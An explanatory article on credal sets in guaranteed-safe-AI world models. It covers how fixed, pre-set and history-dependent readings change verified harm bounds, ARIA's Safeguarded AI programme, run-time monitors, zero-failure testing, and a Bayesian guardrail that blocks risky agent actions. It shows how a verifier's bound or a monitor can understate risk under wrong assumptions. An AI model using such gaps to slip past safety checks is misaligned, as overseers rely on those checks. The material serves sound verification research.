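# What a world model built on a set of probability distributions claims about the world

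## World models that contain a set of distributions

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which the developers of an AI system supply a quantitative guarantee about its behaviour, ideally a mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the family and described its three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure for establishing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model, and in the best case it outputs a proof that others can check. Such a proof is appealing because it covers every case in the world model, including cases that testers could miss.

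A guarantee covers only the cases the world model allows, so a proof that a robot never hits anyone is worth little if everyone in the model stands still. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the world model include every effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err towards allowing more than can really happen. To allow for uncertainty, their definition accepts a single world model, a set of world models, or a distribution over world models. A distribution gives each candidate model a weight, so the verifier can average over them. With a set, which has no weights, the cautious course is to require a guarantee that holds for every model in it.

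Sets also turn up inside a single model. In the formal version of the definition, a world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

where $S$ contains the possible states of the world, $A$ the actions open to the AI system and $O$ the observations it might receive. $\Delta(O \times S)$ is the collection of all probability distributions over the next observation and state, and $\mathcal{P}$ means "sets of". So for each state and action the model returns a set of distributions where an ordinary probabilistic model returns one. Ordinary models still fit the definition, since a set may have one element.

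The main reason to use a set of distributions is to model people. A world model for a self-driving car or a household robot has to include the humans nearby, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and open to inspection. They point out that such a model would itself amount to a generally intelligent AI. They instead propose nondeterminism, in the computer science sense. The model lists a set of possible behaviours for each human, some of which may be random, without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier must check the specification against every combination of behaviours in the set. The model predicts in less detail but stays readable. A system can also combine a precise model of its own brakes and sensors with a much looser model of the public.

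### Credal sets and upper probabilities

Modellers use a set of probability distributions, usually closed and convex, when they cannot justify a single one. The standard name for such a set is a credal set. The idea is much older than AI safety. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits Levi (1980) with helping to establish sets of probability functions as a representation of belief, and Walley (1991) with one of the standard foundations for reasoning with them.

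Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, introduce credal sets with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are green or blue in some unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is 1/3. The probability of green could be anything from 0 to 2/3, and whatever green doesn't take of that 2/3 goes to blue. Each way of splitting the 60 balls gives one distribution, a member of the credal set. The upper probability of an event is the largest probability that any member gives it, and the lower probability is the smallest:

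$$\overline{P}(E) = \max_{P \in K} P(E), \qquad \underline{P}(E) = \min_{P \in K} P(E),$$

where $K$ is the credal set. For green these are 2/3 and 0; for red both are 1/3.

Strictly, 60 balls allow only 61 splits, but a convex set also contains every weighted mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures doesn't change the upper or lower probability of any event, because a mixture of two members gives an event a probability between the two that they give it. Closedness ensures, at least when there are finitely many outcomes, that some member attains the maximum probability.

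A safety example is a robot that carries linen along a hospital corridor and passes a busy doorway. On any one pass, either somebody steps out in front of it or nobody does. The modellers cannot defend a single probability that somebody steps out, but they are willing to say that this probability, $p$, lies between 0.2 and 0.6. Because there are only two outcomes, $p$ determines the whole distribution, so the credal set is the interval from 0.2 to 0.6. The upper probability that somebody steps out is 0.6 and the lower probability is 0.2. The upper probability that nobody does is 0.8 and the lower probability is 0.4.

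Suppose the robot's brakes are well understood, and that it hits somebody on one in a hundred passes where a person steps out. The probability of a collision on one pass is then $0.01p$, which ranges from 0.002 to 0.006 over the credal set. If the specification caps that probability at 0.01, the verifier has to prove that $0.01p \le 0.01$ for every member of the set. Since $0.01p$ grows with $p$, the verifier only has to check $p = 0.6$. This proves that the upper probability of harm is 0.006, which is below the cap.

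With a cap of 0.005 instead, the proof fails because members with $p$ above 0.5 exceed the cap, even though all the others meet it. If the modellers had put a distribution over $p$, such as one that treats all values from 0.2 to 0.6 as equally likely, the collision probability would have averaged 0.004 and the same robot would have passed. So the verdict can depend on whether the modellers were willing to put weights on $p$.

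Real models have many unknown probabilities. If $k$ of them can vary separately, each with two extreme values, there are $2^k$ combinations to check. Liell-Cock and Staton note that computing exact upper and lower probabilities is in general #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. A verifier doesn't need the exact upper probability, because any number that provably lies above it is still a valid ceiling on the risk. Interval arithmetic, which carries a range through the calculation instead of a single number, gives such a ceiling in one pass over the model, though often a loose one. Liell-Cock and Staton also search for the worst member by gradient descent. This is useful for finding bad cases, but it can't certify a ceiling on its own, because the search may stop at a member that isn't the worst and so understate the risk.

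### From a proof about the set to a claim about the world

The most demanding verifiers that Dalrymple and colleagues describe produce a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the bound. "True" here still means true in the model. The corridor proof shows that multiplying any number between 0.2 and 0.6 by 0.01 gives at most 0.006. This is arithmetic, so no event in a hospital could disprove it. The result becomes a claim about the hospital only once someone specifies how the interval relates to the people who walk through the door.

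For a single pass, the interval most obviously means that the real probability lies somewhere in it. But the robot will make thousands of passes, and the interval is compatible with at least three accounts of them. On the fixed-member reading, one member of the set generates all the data, so people step out independently on each pass with the same unknown probability. On the step-by-step reading, some member generates the outcome of each pass, but the member may change from one pass to the next in any way, including the way that is worst for the robot. On the sensitivity reading, the modellers have one precise model, such as $p = 0.4$, and draw the interval around it to see how far the answer moves if that model is somewhat wrong.

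The interval and the one-pass calculation are the same under all three, and the definition of a credal set doesn't help to choose between them. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes two established ways to understand a credal set. From a robust Bayesian perspective, the true data-generating distribution is in the set, but we don't know which one it is. In the older tradition of Bruno de Finetti, probabilities describe which bets an agent will take, and a credal set picks out the gambles whose expected gain is non-negative in the worst case. The second account cannot support a safety claim by itself, because an agent's betting habits imply nothing about a corridor. The first comes closer, but it doesn't specify whether the "true distribution" governs one pass or the whole run of them.

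*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* leaves the same question open in its treatment of human behaviour. The verifier must check every behaviour in the set, but a "behaviour" could be a constant tendency to step out on 30% of passes, or a rule under which a person watches the robot for a week and learns to step out whenever it speeds up. A set of constant tendencies is a much less demanding test than a set that contains rules like that one.

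A programmer who writes down such a model has to specify how its unknown probabilities relate to each other. In Liell-Cock and Staton's programming language, each unknown probability has a name. Choices with the same name share one unknown bias, while choices with different names have unrelated biases. In one example, a program flips a fair coin, and an unknown choice then decides between outcomes R and G after heads, or between R and B after tails. R scores 0, G scores 10 and B scores −10. If the two choices share a name, G and B are always equally likely, so the expected score is exactly 0 whatever the bias. If the names differ, the expected score can be anywhere from −5 to 5. Each choice on its own is equally uncertain in both programs, so the difference comes entirely from how the unknowns relate to each other. The language's compiler rejects a program that uses one name twice in succession,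 because the programmer might mean a single draw used twice or two draws with the same bias.

### Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty in ARIA's programme

Their work receives funding from Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme is building tools for mathematical modelling and verification, so its designers must decide which kinds of uncertainty those tools can express. In version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann calls for a common foundation for modelling languages, within a framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty".

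Bayesian uncertainty is uncertainty that a person can express as probabilities. Someone unsure about the doorway puts a distribution over the possible values of $p$ and updates it by Bayes' rule as people do or don't step out. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can assign probabilities. A credal set is one way to represent it. The robot needs to represent both kinds, using a single probability for its brakes and an interval of probabilities for people stepping out.

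The programme's earlier thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), pairs "probabilistic" with Bayesian and "nondeterministic" with Knightian. The first pairing is harmless, but the second combines cases that a safety claim has to keep separate. Ellsberg's urn is a textbook case of Knightian uncertainty, and its contents don't change between draws, so someone who draws repeatedly with replacement is in the situation of the fixed-member reading. A nondeterministic variable in a program can usually take a new value each time the program reaches it, and whoever verifies the program has to allow for the worst values. Dalrymple has something like this in mind for verification, where one proposed method is an adversarial search for the worst-case resolution of the nondeterministic variables. A framework could use "Knightian uncertainty" in either sense, and what its guarantees meant would depend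 on which sense it used.

This design question is still open. Ammann lists the move from deterministic to probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic" models as one way the programme aims to widen what people can verify. Ammann's example of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened had the system done nothing. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes the theory teams' task as finding ways to represent different sources of uncertainty and to over-approximate real applications soundly, and lists imprecise probability among their areas of expertise. The programme has since prioritised tooling and cybersecurity, with £22m for eight new projects on proving software and hardware secure, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still presents the May 2026 thesis as the current one.

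Ammann also expects that, as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions, which humans must audit carefully. One of those assumptions is how a credal set relates to the data. Part of the plan for catching bad assumptions is run-time monitoring. While the system operates, software checks whether incoming observations are consistent with the mathematical model of the environment and flags anomalies that might matter for safety. Dalrymple wanted the monitor to prioritize the propositions that a safety proof relies on.

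Whether a log is consistent with the model depends on the reading. Suppose that in the hospital corridor somebody steps out on 150 of the first 500 passes and 250 of the next 500. The two rates, 0.3 and 0.5, are both well inside the interval. If a single fixed $p$ had generated all 1,000 outcomes independently, a gap this wide would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million such logs, so a monitor based on the fixed-member reading should raise an alarm. Under the step-by-step reading, the log is consistent with the model because the probability can change between passes. Under the sensitivity reading, the log can't contradict the interval because the interval was never a forecast. The original ceiling of 0.006 on the collision risk per pass still holds after the rate changes. But an operator who had assumed $p$ was fixed, estimated it at 0.3 from the first 500 passes and lowered the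 collision figure to 0.003 would have been running a robot whose real risk had since risen to 0.005.

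## From a set for one step to a set of whole processes

A credal set in a world model usually describes one step, such as one pass of the robot, while a safety limit usually covers a longer period. To check the limit, a verifier needs a law for the whole sequence of steps, meaning a probability for every possible run of outcomes. With one precise model and independent steps, there is only one such law, because the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A credal set allows many laws, and the modellers have to decide which to include.

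Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, worked through this decision using coloured balls in urns. They point out that the different definitions of independence are essentially equivalent in ordinary probability theory, so nobody has to choose between them. For sets of distributions, they give six definitions that are not equivalent and generally produce different sets of laws from the same one-step sets. Three matter here. One matches the fixed-member reading, and the other two are versions of the step-by-step reading that differ in whether the choice of member can depend on what has already happened.

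### Three ways to extend the set

Write $K$ for the credal set of one step and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the outcomes of $n$ steps. Under the fixed-member reading, one member $p$ governs every step and the steps are independent:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{fixed}} = \Big\{ P : P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i), \; p \in K \Big\}.$$

This construction is usually called repetition independence. In the urn version, somebody draws one ball from each of two urns. Both urns hold the same mix of colours, but nobody knows exactly what that mix is.

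For the step-by-step reading it helps to imagine a player, nature, who picks the member at each step, although nothing need really be choosing. Suppose first that nature has to write down the whole schedule before the run begins. The members may then differ from step to step, but they can't depend on any outcome. This is a pre-set choice:

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{pre-set}} = \Big\{ P : P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x_i), \; p_1,\dots,p_n \in K \Big\}.$$

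Here the two urns may hold different mixes. T'Joens and De Bock (2021), in *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains*, call this complete independence. Many authors call it strong independence, usually after expanding the set of laws to include all their weighted mixtures.

If nature may instead look at the outcomes so far before each pick, the result is a history-dependent choice:

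$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{history}} = \Big\{ P : P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) \Big\},$$

where $p_i(\,\cdot \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ must belong to $K$ for every possible history. In the urn version there are three urns, and the colour of the first ball decides which of the other two supplies the second. The standard name is epistemic irrelevance, which is easy to misread. The past is irrelevant to the range of probabilities that the modellers allow for the next step, since that range is always $K$. It may be highly relevant to which probability in the range applies.

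Each set contains the one before it, because a fixed member is a pre-set schedule that uses the same member at every step, and a pre-set schedule is a history-dependent rule that ignores the history. With two possible outcomes per step, a fixed-member law over ten steps has one unknown probability, a pre-set law has ten, and a history-dependent law has 1,023, one for each history that can precede a step. *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* (Škulj, 2025) gives the same inclusions for Markov models, in which the credal set for the next step depends on the current state.

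The upper probability of any harm is a maximum over the set, so it can only stay the same or rise as the set expands from fixed to pre-set to history-dependent choices. A ceiling proved for history-dependent choices therefore also holds for the other two constructions. A ceiling proved for a fixed member may fail for either of the others.

### A machine over two days

Suppose a machine runs in either mode 1 or mode 2 each day. Its makers can say only that the probability of mode 1 is between 0.2 and 0.6 on each day. The machine is damaged if its mode on day two differs from its mode on day one. The specification requires the probability of damage to be at most 0.6.

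A precise model that puts the probability of mode 1 at 0.4, independently each day, gives

$$0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48.$$

With a fixed but unknown member $p$, the probability of damage is $p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$. This peaks at $p = 0.5$, which is inside the interval, so the upper probability of damage is 0.50. A verifier that checked only the endpoints, $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.6$, would compute 0.32 and 0.48 and miss this maximum, although checking the endpoints was enough for a single pass in the corridor.

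With a pre-set choice there are two unknowns, $p_1$ for day one and $p_2$ for day two, and the probability of damage is

$$p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2.$$

With $p_2$ fixed, this is linear in $p_1$, so its largest value is at an end of the interval. The same is true for $p_2$ with $p_1$ fixed, so we only need to check four combinations. Using the same value on both days gives 0.32 for 0.2 and 0.48 for 0.6. Using 0.6 on one day and 0.2 on the other gives $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$ in either order.

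For a history-dependent choice, it's easiest to start with day two. If the machine was in mode 1 on day one, damage requires mode 2, and the member 0.2 makes that as likely as possible, at 0.8. If it was in mode 2, damage requires mode 1, and the member 0.6 gives that a probability of 0.6. Working back to day one, the probability of damage is

$$0.8\,p_1 + 0.6\,(1-p_1) = 0.6 + 0.2\,p_1,$$

which is largest at $p_1 = 0.6$, where it equals 0.72.

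So the machine meets the limit of 0.6 if the member is fixed or pre-set, but exceeds it if the member can depend on history. The increase from 0.56 to 0.72 comes entirely from runs that begin in mode 2. The worst pre-set schedule that starts with 0.6 has to use 0.2 next whatever happens, including on the 40% of runs that begin in mode 2. A history-dependent rule switches to 0.6 on those runs, which raises their probability of damage from 0.2 to 0.6 and the overall probability by $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. An operator who tends to rest whichever part of the machine ran yesterday would push the probabilities in this direction without meaning any harm.

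The three constructions give the same upper probability for some events, such as the machine being in mode 1 at least once. This event is most likely when mode 1 is as likely as possible on each day, whatever has happened so far. The chance of missing mode 1 on both days is then $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$, so the upper probability is 0.84 under all three constructions. Changing members between steps cannot raise it, because the same member makes mode 1 most likely at every step and after every history.

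Some cases are intermediate. Consider mode 1 on day one followed by mode 2 on day two. A fixed member gives this a probability of $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. A pre-set choice can use $p = 0.6$ and then $p = 0.2$, which gives $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, and a history-dependent choice can't do better. Couso and colleagues show more generally that if the outcomes an event allows at each step don't depend on the other steps, pre-set and history-dependent choices give it the same upper and lower probabilities, which are the products of the one-step upper and lower probabilities. "The modes differ" doesn't meet this condition, because what counts as damage on day two depends on day one.

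| Event | Fixed member | Pre-set choice | History-dependent choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modes differ (damage) | 0.32 to 0.50 | 0.32 to 0.56 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| Mode 1, then mode 2 | 0.16 to 0.25 | 0.08 to 0.48 | 0.08 to 0.48 |
| Mode 1 at least once | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.84 | 0.36 to 0.84 |

*Lower and upper probabilities over two days, when the probability of mode 1 on each day is between 0.2 and 0.6.*

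### Weaker and stronger links between steps

If the makers knew the interval for each day but nothing about how the days were related, a case Couso and colleagues call unknown interaction, they would have to allow a law under which the modes on the two days always differ, with each order equally likely. Mode 1 then has probability 0.5 on each day, as the interval permits, and damage is certain. Even the history-dependent construction excludes this law, because it requires the probability of mode 1 on day two to stay between 0.2 and 0.6 after day one is known.

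Knowledge can also link the steps without making them identical. In the urn examples, the first urn has 5 red balls, 2 white and 3 of unknown colour, and the second has 3 red, 3 white and 4 unknown. If the draws are independent and the unknown balls can be any colour, the probability that two balls, one from each urn, have the same colour is between 0.38 and 0.62. If we learn that all seven unknown balls share one colour, the range narrows to between 0.50 and 0.62. The machine's steps could be linked in a similar way if, for example, its makers knew that the probability of mode 1 drifts by no more than 0.05 a day. The set of laws would then be larger than the fixed-member set and smaller than the pre-set one.

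When choices can depend on history, the interval applies to each day given the days before it, but not given the days after it. In the worst case for the machine, the run "mode 1, then mode 2" has probability 0.48 and mode 2 on day two has probability 0.64. Somebody who saw only that day two was in mode 2 would therefore give mode 1 on day one a probability of 0.75, which is outside the interval. Couso and colleagues define a symmetric version, epistemic independence, which forbids this by requiring that neither outcome change the range for the other. It would lower the ceiling on damage from 0.72 to 24/35 (about 0.69). The extra requirement is hard to justify for a process in time, because the makers gave their interval for what happens next, not for what a later observer could infer about the day before.

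Couso, Moral and Walley disagreed slightly about which construction a modeller should use by default. They agreed that strong independence is usually right when the steps are separate random experiments. Where no such random mechanism is known, Walley preferred the epistemic concepts, because these assume nothing about how the outcomes arise. Couso and Moral thought strong independence was justified whenever physical processes with no causal connection produce the outcomes. Their later review with Walley, *A survey of concepts of independence for imprecise probabilities* (2000), lists both strong and epistemic independence as the most frequently applicable concepts. The causal test is useful for a safety model, but the processes being modelled often fail it. People who walk past a robot every day can see what it did yesterday, so a model that assumes a pre-set choice for them has to justify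 that assumption.

### Averages of fixed members

Someone who accepts the fixed-member reading may still want to average over the possible members. Suppose the machine came from one of two factories, with equal probability. Machines from the first factory have $p = 0.2$ every day, and those from the second have $p = 0.6$. The probability of mode 1 is then 0.4 on day one and also 0.4 on day two. But the probability of mode 1 on both days is the average of 0.04 and 0.36, which is 0.20, whereas independence would require $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$. The days are not independent because a day in mode 1 is evidence that the machine came from the second factory. It raises the probability of mode 1 on the next day to 0.5, and a day in mode 2 lowers it to 1/3.

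So the average of two independent laws is exchangeable but not independent. Exchangeable means that the probability of a run depends on how often each outcome occurs, not on the order. Here, "mode 1, then mode 2" and "mode 2, then mode 1" both have probability 0.20. Averaging any collection of members with any weights also gives an exchangeable law, a standard result that appears in *De Finetti's theorem and related results for infinite weighted exchangeable sequences* (2023).

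De Finetti's theorem is the converse for infinite sequences. If an infinite sequence is exchangeable, its law is a weighted average of laws with independent, identically distributed steps. This can fail for finite sequences. The two-day law under which the modes always differ is exchangeable, like drawing two cards without replacement from a box that holds one card for each mode. But no average of fixed members produces this law, since every such average gives damage a probability of at most 0.50. Judging only that the order of two days is irrelevant therefore doesn't justify the limit of 0.50.

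*Exchangeable lower previsions* (De Cooman, Quaeghebeur and Miranda, 2008) extends the theorem to sets of distributions. It shows that a model of an infinite exchangeable sequence amounts to a set of bounds on the expected values of polynomials in the unknown one-step probabilities. For example, the machine's probability of damage is the polynomial $2p - 2p^2$, and the fixed-member ceiling is the largest value of that polynomial on the interval.

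### What the convex hull changes

The convex hull of a set of laws is the set together with all weighted averages of its members. As with Ellsberg's urn, adding the averages does not change any upper or lower probability, so the fixed-member ceiling on damage stays at 0.50 and the pre-set ceiling at 0.56. Strong independence is the convex hull of complete independence, so it gives the same bounds. T'Joens and De Bock leave it out of their study partly for this reason and partly because, in their view, it lacks a clear meaning of its own.

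Taking the hull changes the set's implications for data. The days are independent under every law in the original fixed-member set, but dependent under most laws in the hull. This difference can't be detected from one machine's log, because each machine in the factory example has a single $p$ throughout its life, so its log looks exactly like that of a machine with a fixed member. The dependence would show up only across many machines.

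Taking the hull can also change decisions. Cozman's *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* describes an example by Kyburg and Pittarelli with three possible acts and two distributions. One act has an expected payoff of 3.125 under both distributions. Another has 4.375 under the first and 1.875 under the second. A compromise act has 3.5625 under the first and 2.9375 under the second, so it isn't the best under either. Under an equal mixture of the two distributions, the compromise has 3.25 and the other two acts have 3.125. A decision-maker who permits any act that is best under at least one distribution would therefore rule out the compromise before taking the hull and permit it afterwards. This could matter to someone choosing among several designs, but not to someone checking one design against a limit.

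Averaging the laws for a whole run doesn't change the bounds, but filling in the one-step set first can. Suppose the factory story is exactly right and $p$ can only be 0.2 or 0.6. The fixed-member ceiling on damage is then 0.48. If a modeller replaces these two values with the interval between them, as the definition of a credal set suggests, the ceiling rises to 0.50, because $p = 0.5$ is now a member. Couso and colleagues found the same effect in an urn example, where filling in the gaps between four possible proportions of red balls raised an upper expected payoff from 1.120 to 1.125. These increases are small and make the bounds more cautious. The pre-set and history-dependent ceilings for the machine don't change, because their worst cases use only 0.2 and 0.6.

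### Two meanings of "sensitivity analysis"

Work on these constructions often uses the phrase "sensitivity analysis", but rarely in the sense an engineer would expect. Škulj uses it for the fixed-member reading, in which a process follows the same unknown probabilities at every step. T'Joens and De Bock use "sensitivity analysis interpretation" more broadly, for any model in which some precise process is the true one and the modellers don't know which. They apply it to fixed, pre-set and history-dependent choices. Cozman uses a related phrase from Walley, "sensitivity interpretation", and illustrates it with several experts who agree that two quantities are independent but disagree about the probabilities.

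The sensitivity reading is different from all of these and starts from one precise model, such as the one with $p = 0.4$ that gave 0.48 for the machine. An engineer who reports that this figure "stayed below 0.6 in a sensitivity analysis" may have tried other constant values of $p$ and found at most 0.50. In the broader usage, the analysis could also include processes that react to their own past, and then the statement would be false. A reader needs to know which variations the engineer allowed and how large they were.

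### Reused and fresh choices in modelling languages

The same question arises when somebody writes the model as a program. The named choices described earlier resolve it, and *Compositional imprecise probability* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2024) shows why a language needs them. For example, a program might flip a fair coin and then, in each branch, draw from an urn whose contents are completely unknown. The two branches could share one urn or each have their own.

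They prove that a language can't distinguish these cases if its unknown draws have no names and it keeps two ordinary rules for rearranging code. One rule lets a programmer swap two lines that don't depend on each other and drop a line whose result isn't used. The other lets a programmer move a line that begins both branches to before the branching point, or the reverse. Consider a program that makes a single unknown draw before a coin flip. A programmer can swap the two lines, then copy the draw into both branches. The programmer can then rename the variable in one branch, add an unused draw to each branch so that both contain the same two draws, and move the pair back to the front. The rules allow every step, but the program now has two unknown draws instead of one, and the set of possible distributions has grown. Names prevent this because both copies of the original draw keep its name.

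In the machine example, day one corresponds to the coin. The program branches on the mode of day one and makes an unknown choice for day two in each branch. If both branches use the same name for this choice, it is pre-set and the ceiling is 0.56. If the branches use different names, the choice can depend on history and the ceiling rises to 0.72.

The usual mathematical method for chaining sets of distributions doesn't name the choices, and it allows a different choice for every intermediate outcome. Liell-Cock and Staton prove that the bounds from their named version are never wider than those from the usual method and are sometimes narrower. A tool that chains credal sets in the usual way therefore computes history-dependent bounds, whether or not its user intended them. These bounds are safe, but using them may lead modellers to reject a system that would have passed under their real assumptions.

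An example from the later language by Liell-Cock and Staton shows how much this can matter. A robot starts on one side of a road and tries to move forward twice, first to the middle and then to the far side. Each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and the program gives each attempt its own name. The robot's chance of ending in the middle is then at most 0.48. The second attempt has the same name whether or not the first succeeded, so its probability can't depend on the first result. If it could, the chance of ending in the middle could be as high as 0.60. In that worst case, the robot has a 0.6 chance of reaching the middle and then a 0.4 chance of getting stuck there, plus a 0.4 chance of failing at first and then a 0.9 chance of moving into the middle.

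The fixed-member reading is harder to write in these languages. The 2024 paper allows only one draw from each unknown urn and does not cover repeated draws to learn an urn's contents. The later compiler bans using a name twice in succession, which rules out the obvious way to write this reading. A programmer might get round the ban by making one unknown choice and reusing the result. The language builds the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 as an unknown choice between a coin with bias 0.2 and a coin with bias 0.6, which is correct for a single flip. But a program that picks one coin and flips it on both days describes only the two factories, not the whole interval. It gives an upper probability of damage of 0.48, so with a limit of 0.49 the verifier would pass a machine whose real probability of damage, at $p = 0.5$, is 0.50.

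## One fixed but unknown distribution

Under the fixed-member reading, there is one member of the credal set $K$ such that every outcome, past or future, is an independent draw from it. The step-by-step reading requires only that for every step there is a member, which could differ from one step to the next.

The assertion combines two assumptions, that the member is fixed and that the draws are independent, and either can fail without the other. In the hospital corridor, the probability $p$ that somebody steps out lies between 0.2 and 0.6. If $p$ is 0.3 on morning passes and 0.5 on afternoon passes, the passes may well be independent, but the member isn't fixed. Suppose instead that passes come in blocks of ten, and somebody steps out on either every pass in a block or none, with a 0.4 chance of every pass. Each pass then has the same probability, 0.4, but the passes aren't independent,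 because the outcome of the first pass in a block determines the other nine.

### Using data to shrink the set

If both assumptions hold, past outcomes are evidence about future ones, and an operator can use a log to remove members from the set. The standard tool is a confidence set. This is a rule that turns a log into a subset $C$ of $K$ such that, whichever member is the true one,

$$P_p\big(p \in C(X_1,\dots,X_n)\big) \ge 1-\delta \quad \text{for every } p \in K.$$

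The probability is over the random log; the true member is fixed. With $\delta = 0.05$, the rule produces a set that leaves out the true member for at most 5% of possible logs. An operator can't tell from the set whether their log is one of these.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple confidence set. For $n$ independent outcomes that are each 0 or 1, the observed frequency $\hat p$ satisfies

$$P\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

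For $n = 1{,}000$, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.043. So if somebody steps out on 400 of 1,000 passes, the confidence set runs from 0.357 to 0.443. The upper bound on the collision probability, $0.01p$, falls from 0.006 to about 0.0044.

Another approach uses likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, keep every model whose likelihood is at least a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of the best model's. With $\alpha = 0.15$, the values from about 0.37 to 0.43 would remain for the corridor log. For one unknown probability and a long log, this is close to a 95% confidence set, but $\alpha$ is not itself a confidence level, and the same $\alpha$ corresponds to a different level when there are more unknowns.

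More data don't always help. Suppose the corridor camera recorded nothing on 100 of 1,000 passes, and somebody stepped out on 360 of the other 900. If the camera fails at random, 0.4 is still a fair estimate of how often somebody steps out. If it tends to fail when the doorway is crowded, the frequency over all 1,000 passes could be as high as 0.46, and another year of recording would leave the same gap. Zaffalon and Miranda (2009), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, point out that one usually can't learn from data about the process that hides some of them. Their rule handles missing values in the usual way when they are known to be missing at random, and considers every possible way of filling in the rest.

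### 3,000 trials without a failure

Safety testers often have logs with no failures at all. Suppose a system completes 3,000 independent trials without failing, and each trial has the same unknown failure probability $q$. The chance of such a clean log is $(1-q)^{3000}$, which is 0.0497 for $q = 0.001$ and lower for any larger $q$. A tester who rules out every $q$ that would make the clean log less than 5% likely is left with values up to about 0.001. This is the 95% upper limit. In general it is

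$$q_{\max} = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n},$$

or roughly $3/n$ at 95%, so a limit of 0.0001 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Hoeffding's inequality would give a limit of only 0.022 for the same 3,000 trials. It has to cover probabilities near one half, where frequencies scatter much more.

The limit of 0.001 assumes that trials are independent and that they all have the same failure probability. If trials came in blocks of ten that always succeed or fail together, the log would contain only 300 independent outcomes and the limit would rise to about 0.01. If the failure probability can change from trial to trial, a log without failures does not by itself limit the failure probability of the next trial.

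A cleverer test can't do much better. *agent-risk* (2026), which is about approving changes to AI agents, gives a lower bound on the expected number of test episodes. Suppose a test approves an agent with probability at most $\alpha$ when its harm probability exceeds a limit $q^*$, and with probability at least $1-\beta$ when its harm probability is some lower value $q$. Then the test needs on average at least

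$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\,\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(q,\,q^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b},$$

episodes. With $q^* = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, a test that always approves a completely harmless agent needs at least 2,995 episodes, which is exactly what the zero-failure test uses. An agent with a harm probability of 0.0005 is also within the limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without harm. A test that approves this agent 95% of the time needs at least 17,000 episodes on average.

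### Harm bounds when one unknown theory is true

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the fixed-member idea to whole theories of the world. They want a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's action when the probability of harm is too high. They start from a countable list of theories, one of which generates the data, and each theory gives a harm probability for each action. They compare the list to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows who. If the guardrail averages the forecasts, the other members may outvote the correct one. Acting on the highest forecast is safe, but it lets the most alarmist member decide everything. The compromise is to take each forecast seriously in proportion to the theory's posterior, which is the probability of the theory given a prior and the data.

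For independent data, the guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximises the posterior multiplied by the harm probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some number of observations, and from then on,

$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le h_{\tilde\tau}(x),$$

where $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $h_\tau(x)$ is the probability of harm that a theory $\tau$ gives to action $x$ in its context, given the observations so far. The reason is simple. With enough independent data the true theory has the highest posterior. If another theory still wins on the product of posterior and harm probability, it must be because it gives harm a higher probability than the true theory does.

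The number of observations needed depends on how much the theories differ, and the theorem doesn't give it. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the true theory's posterior odds against a rival by the relative entropy between the two theories, which for two coins is the kl function above. If the true $p$ is 0.3, then 50 passes typically multiply its odds against a rival value of 0.5 by about 60. Against a rival of 0.31, the same increase takes about 17,500 passes.

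For dependent data, each theory is a law for the whole infinite sequence of observations, so it may let the probability of harm depend on everything that has happened so far. One unknown theory still governs the entire sequence. The fixed part of the reading therefore survives even though the draws are no longer independent. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it. Call the kept set $I^\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

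$$h_{\tau^*}(x) \le \max_{\tau \in I^{\alpha}} h_\tau(x)$$

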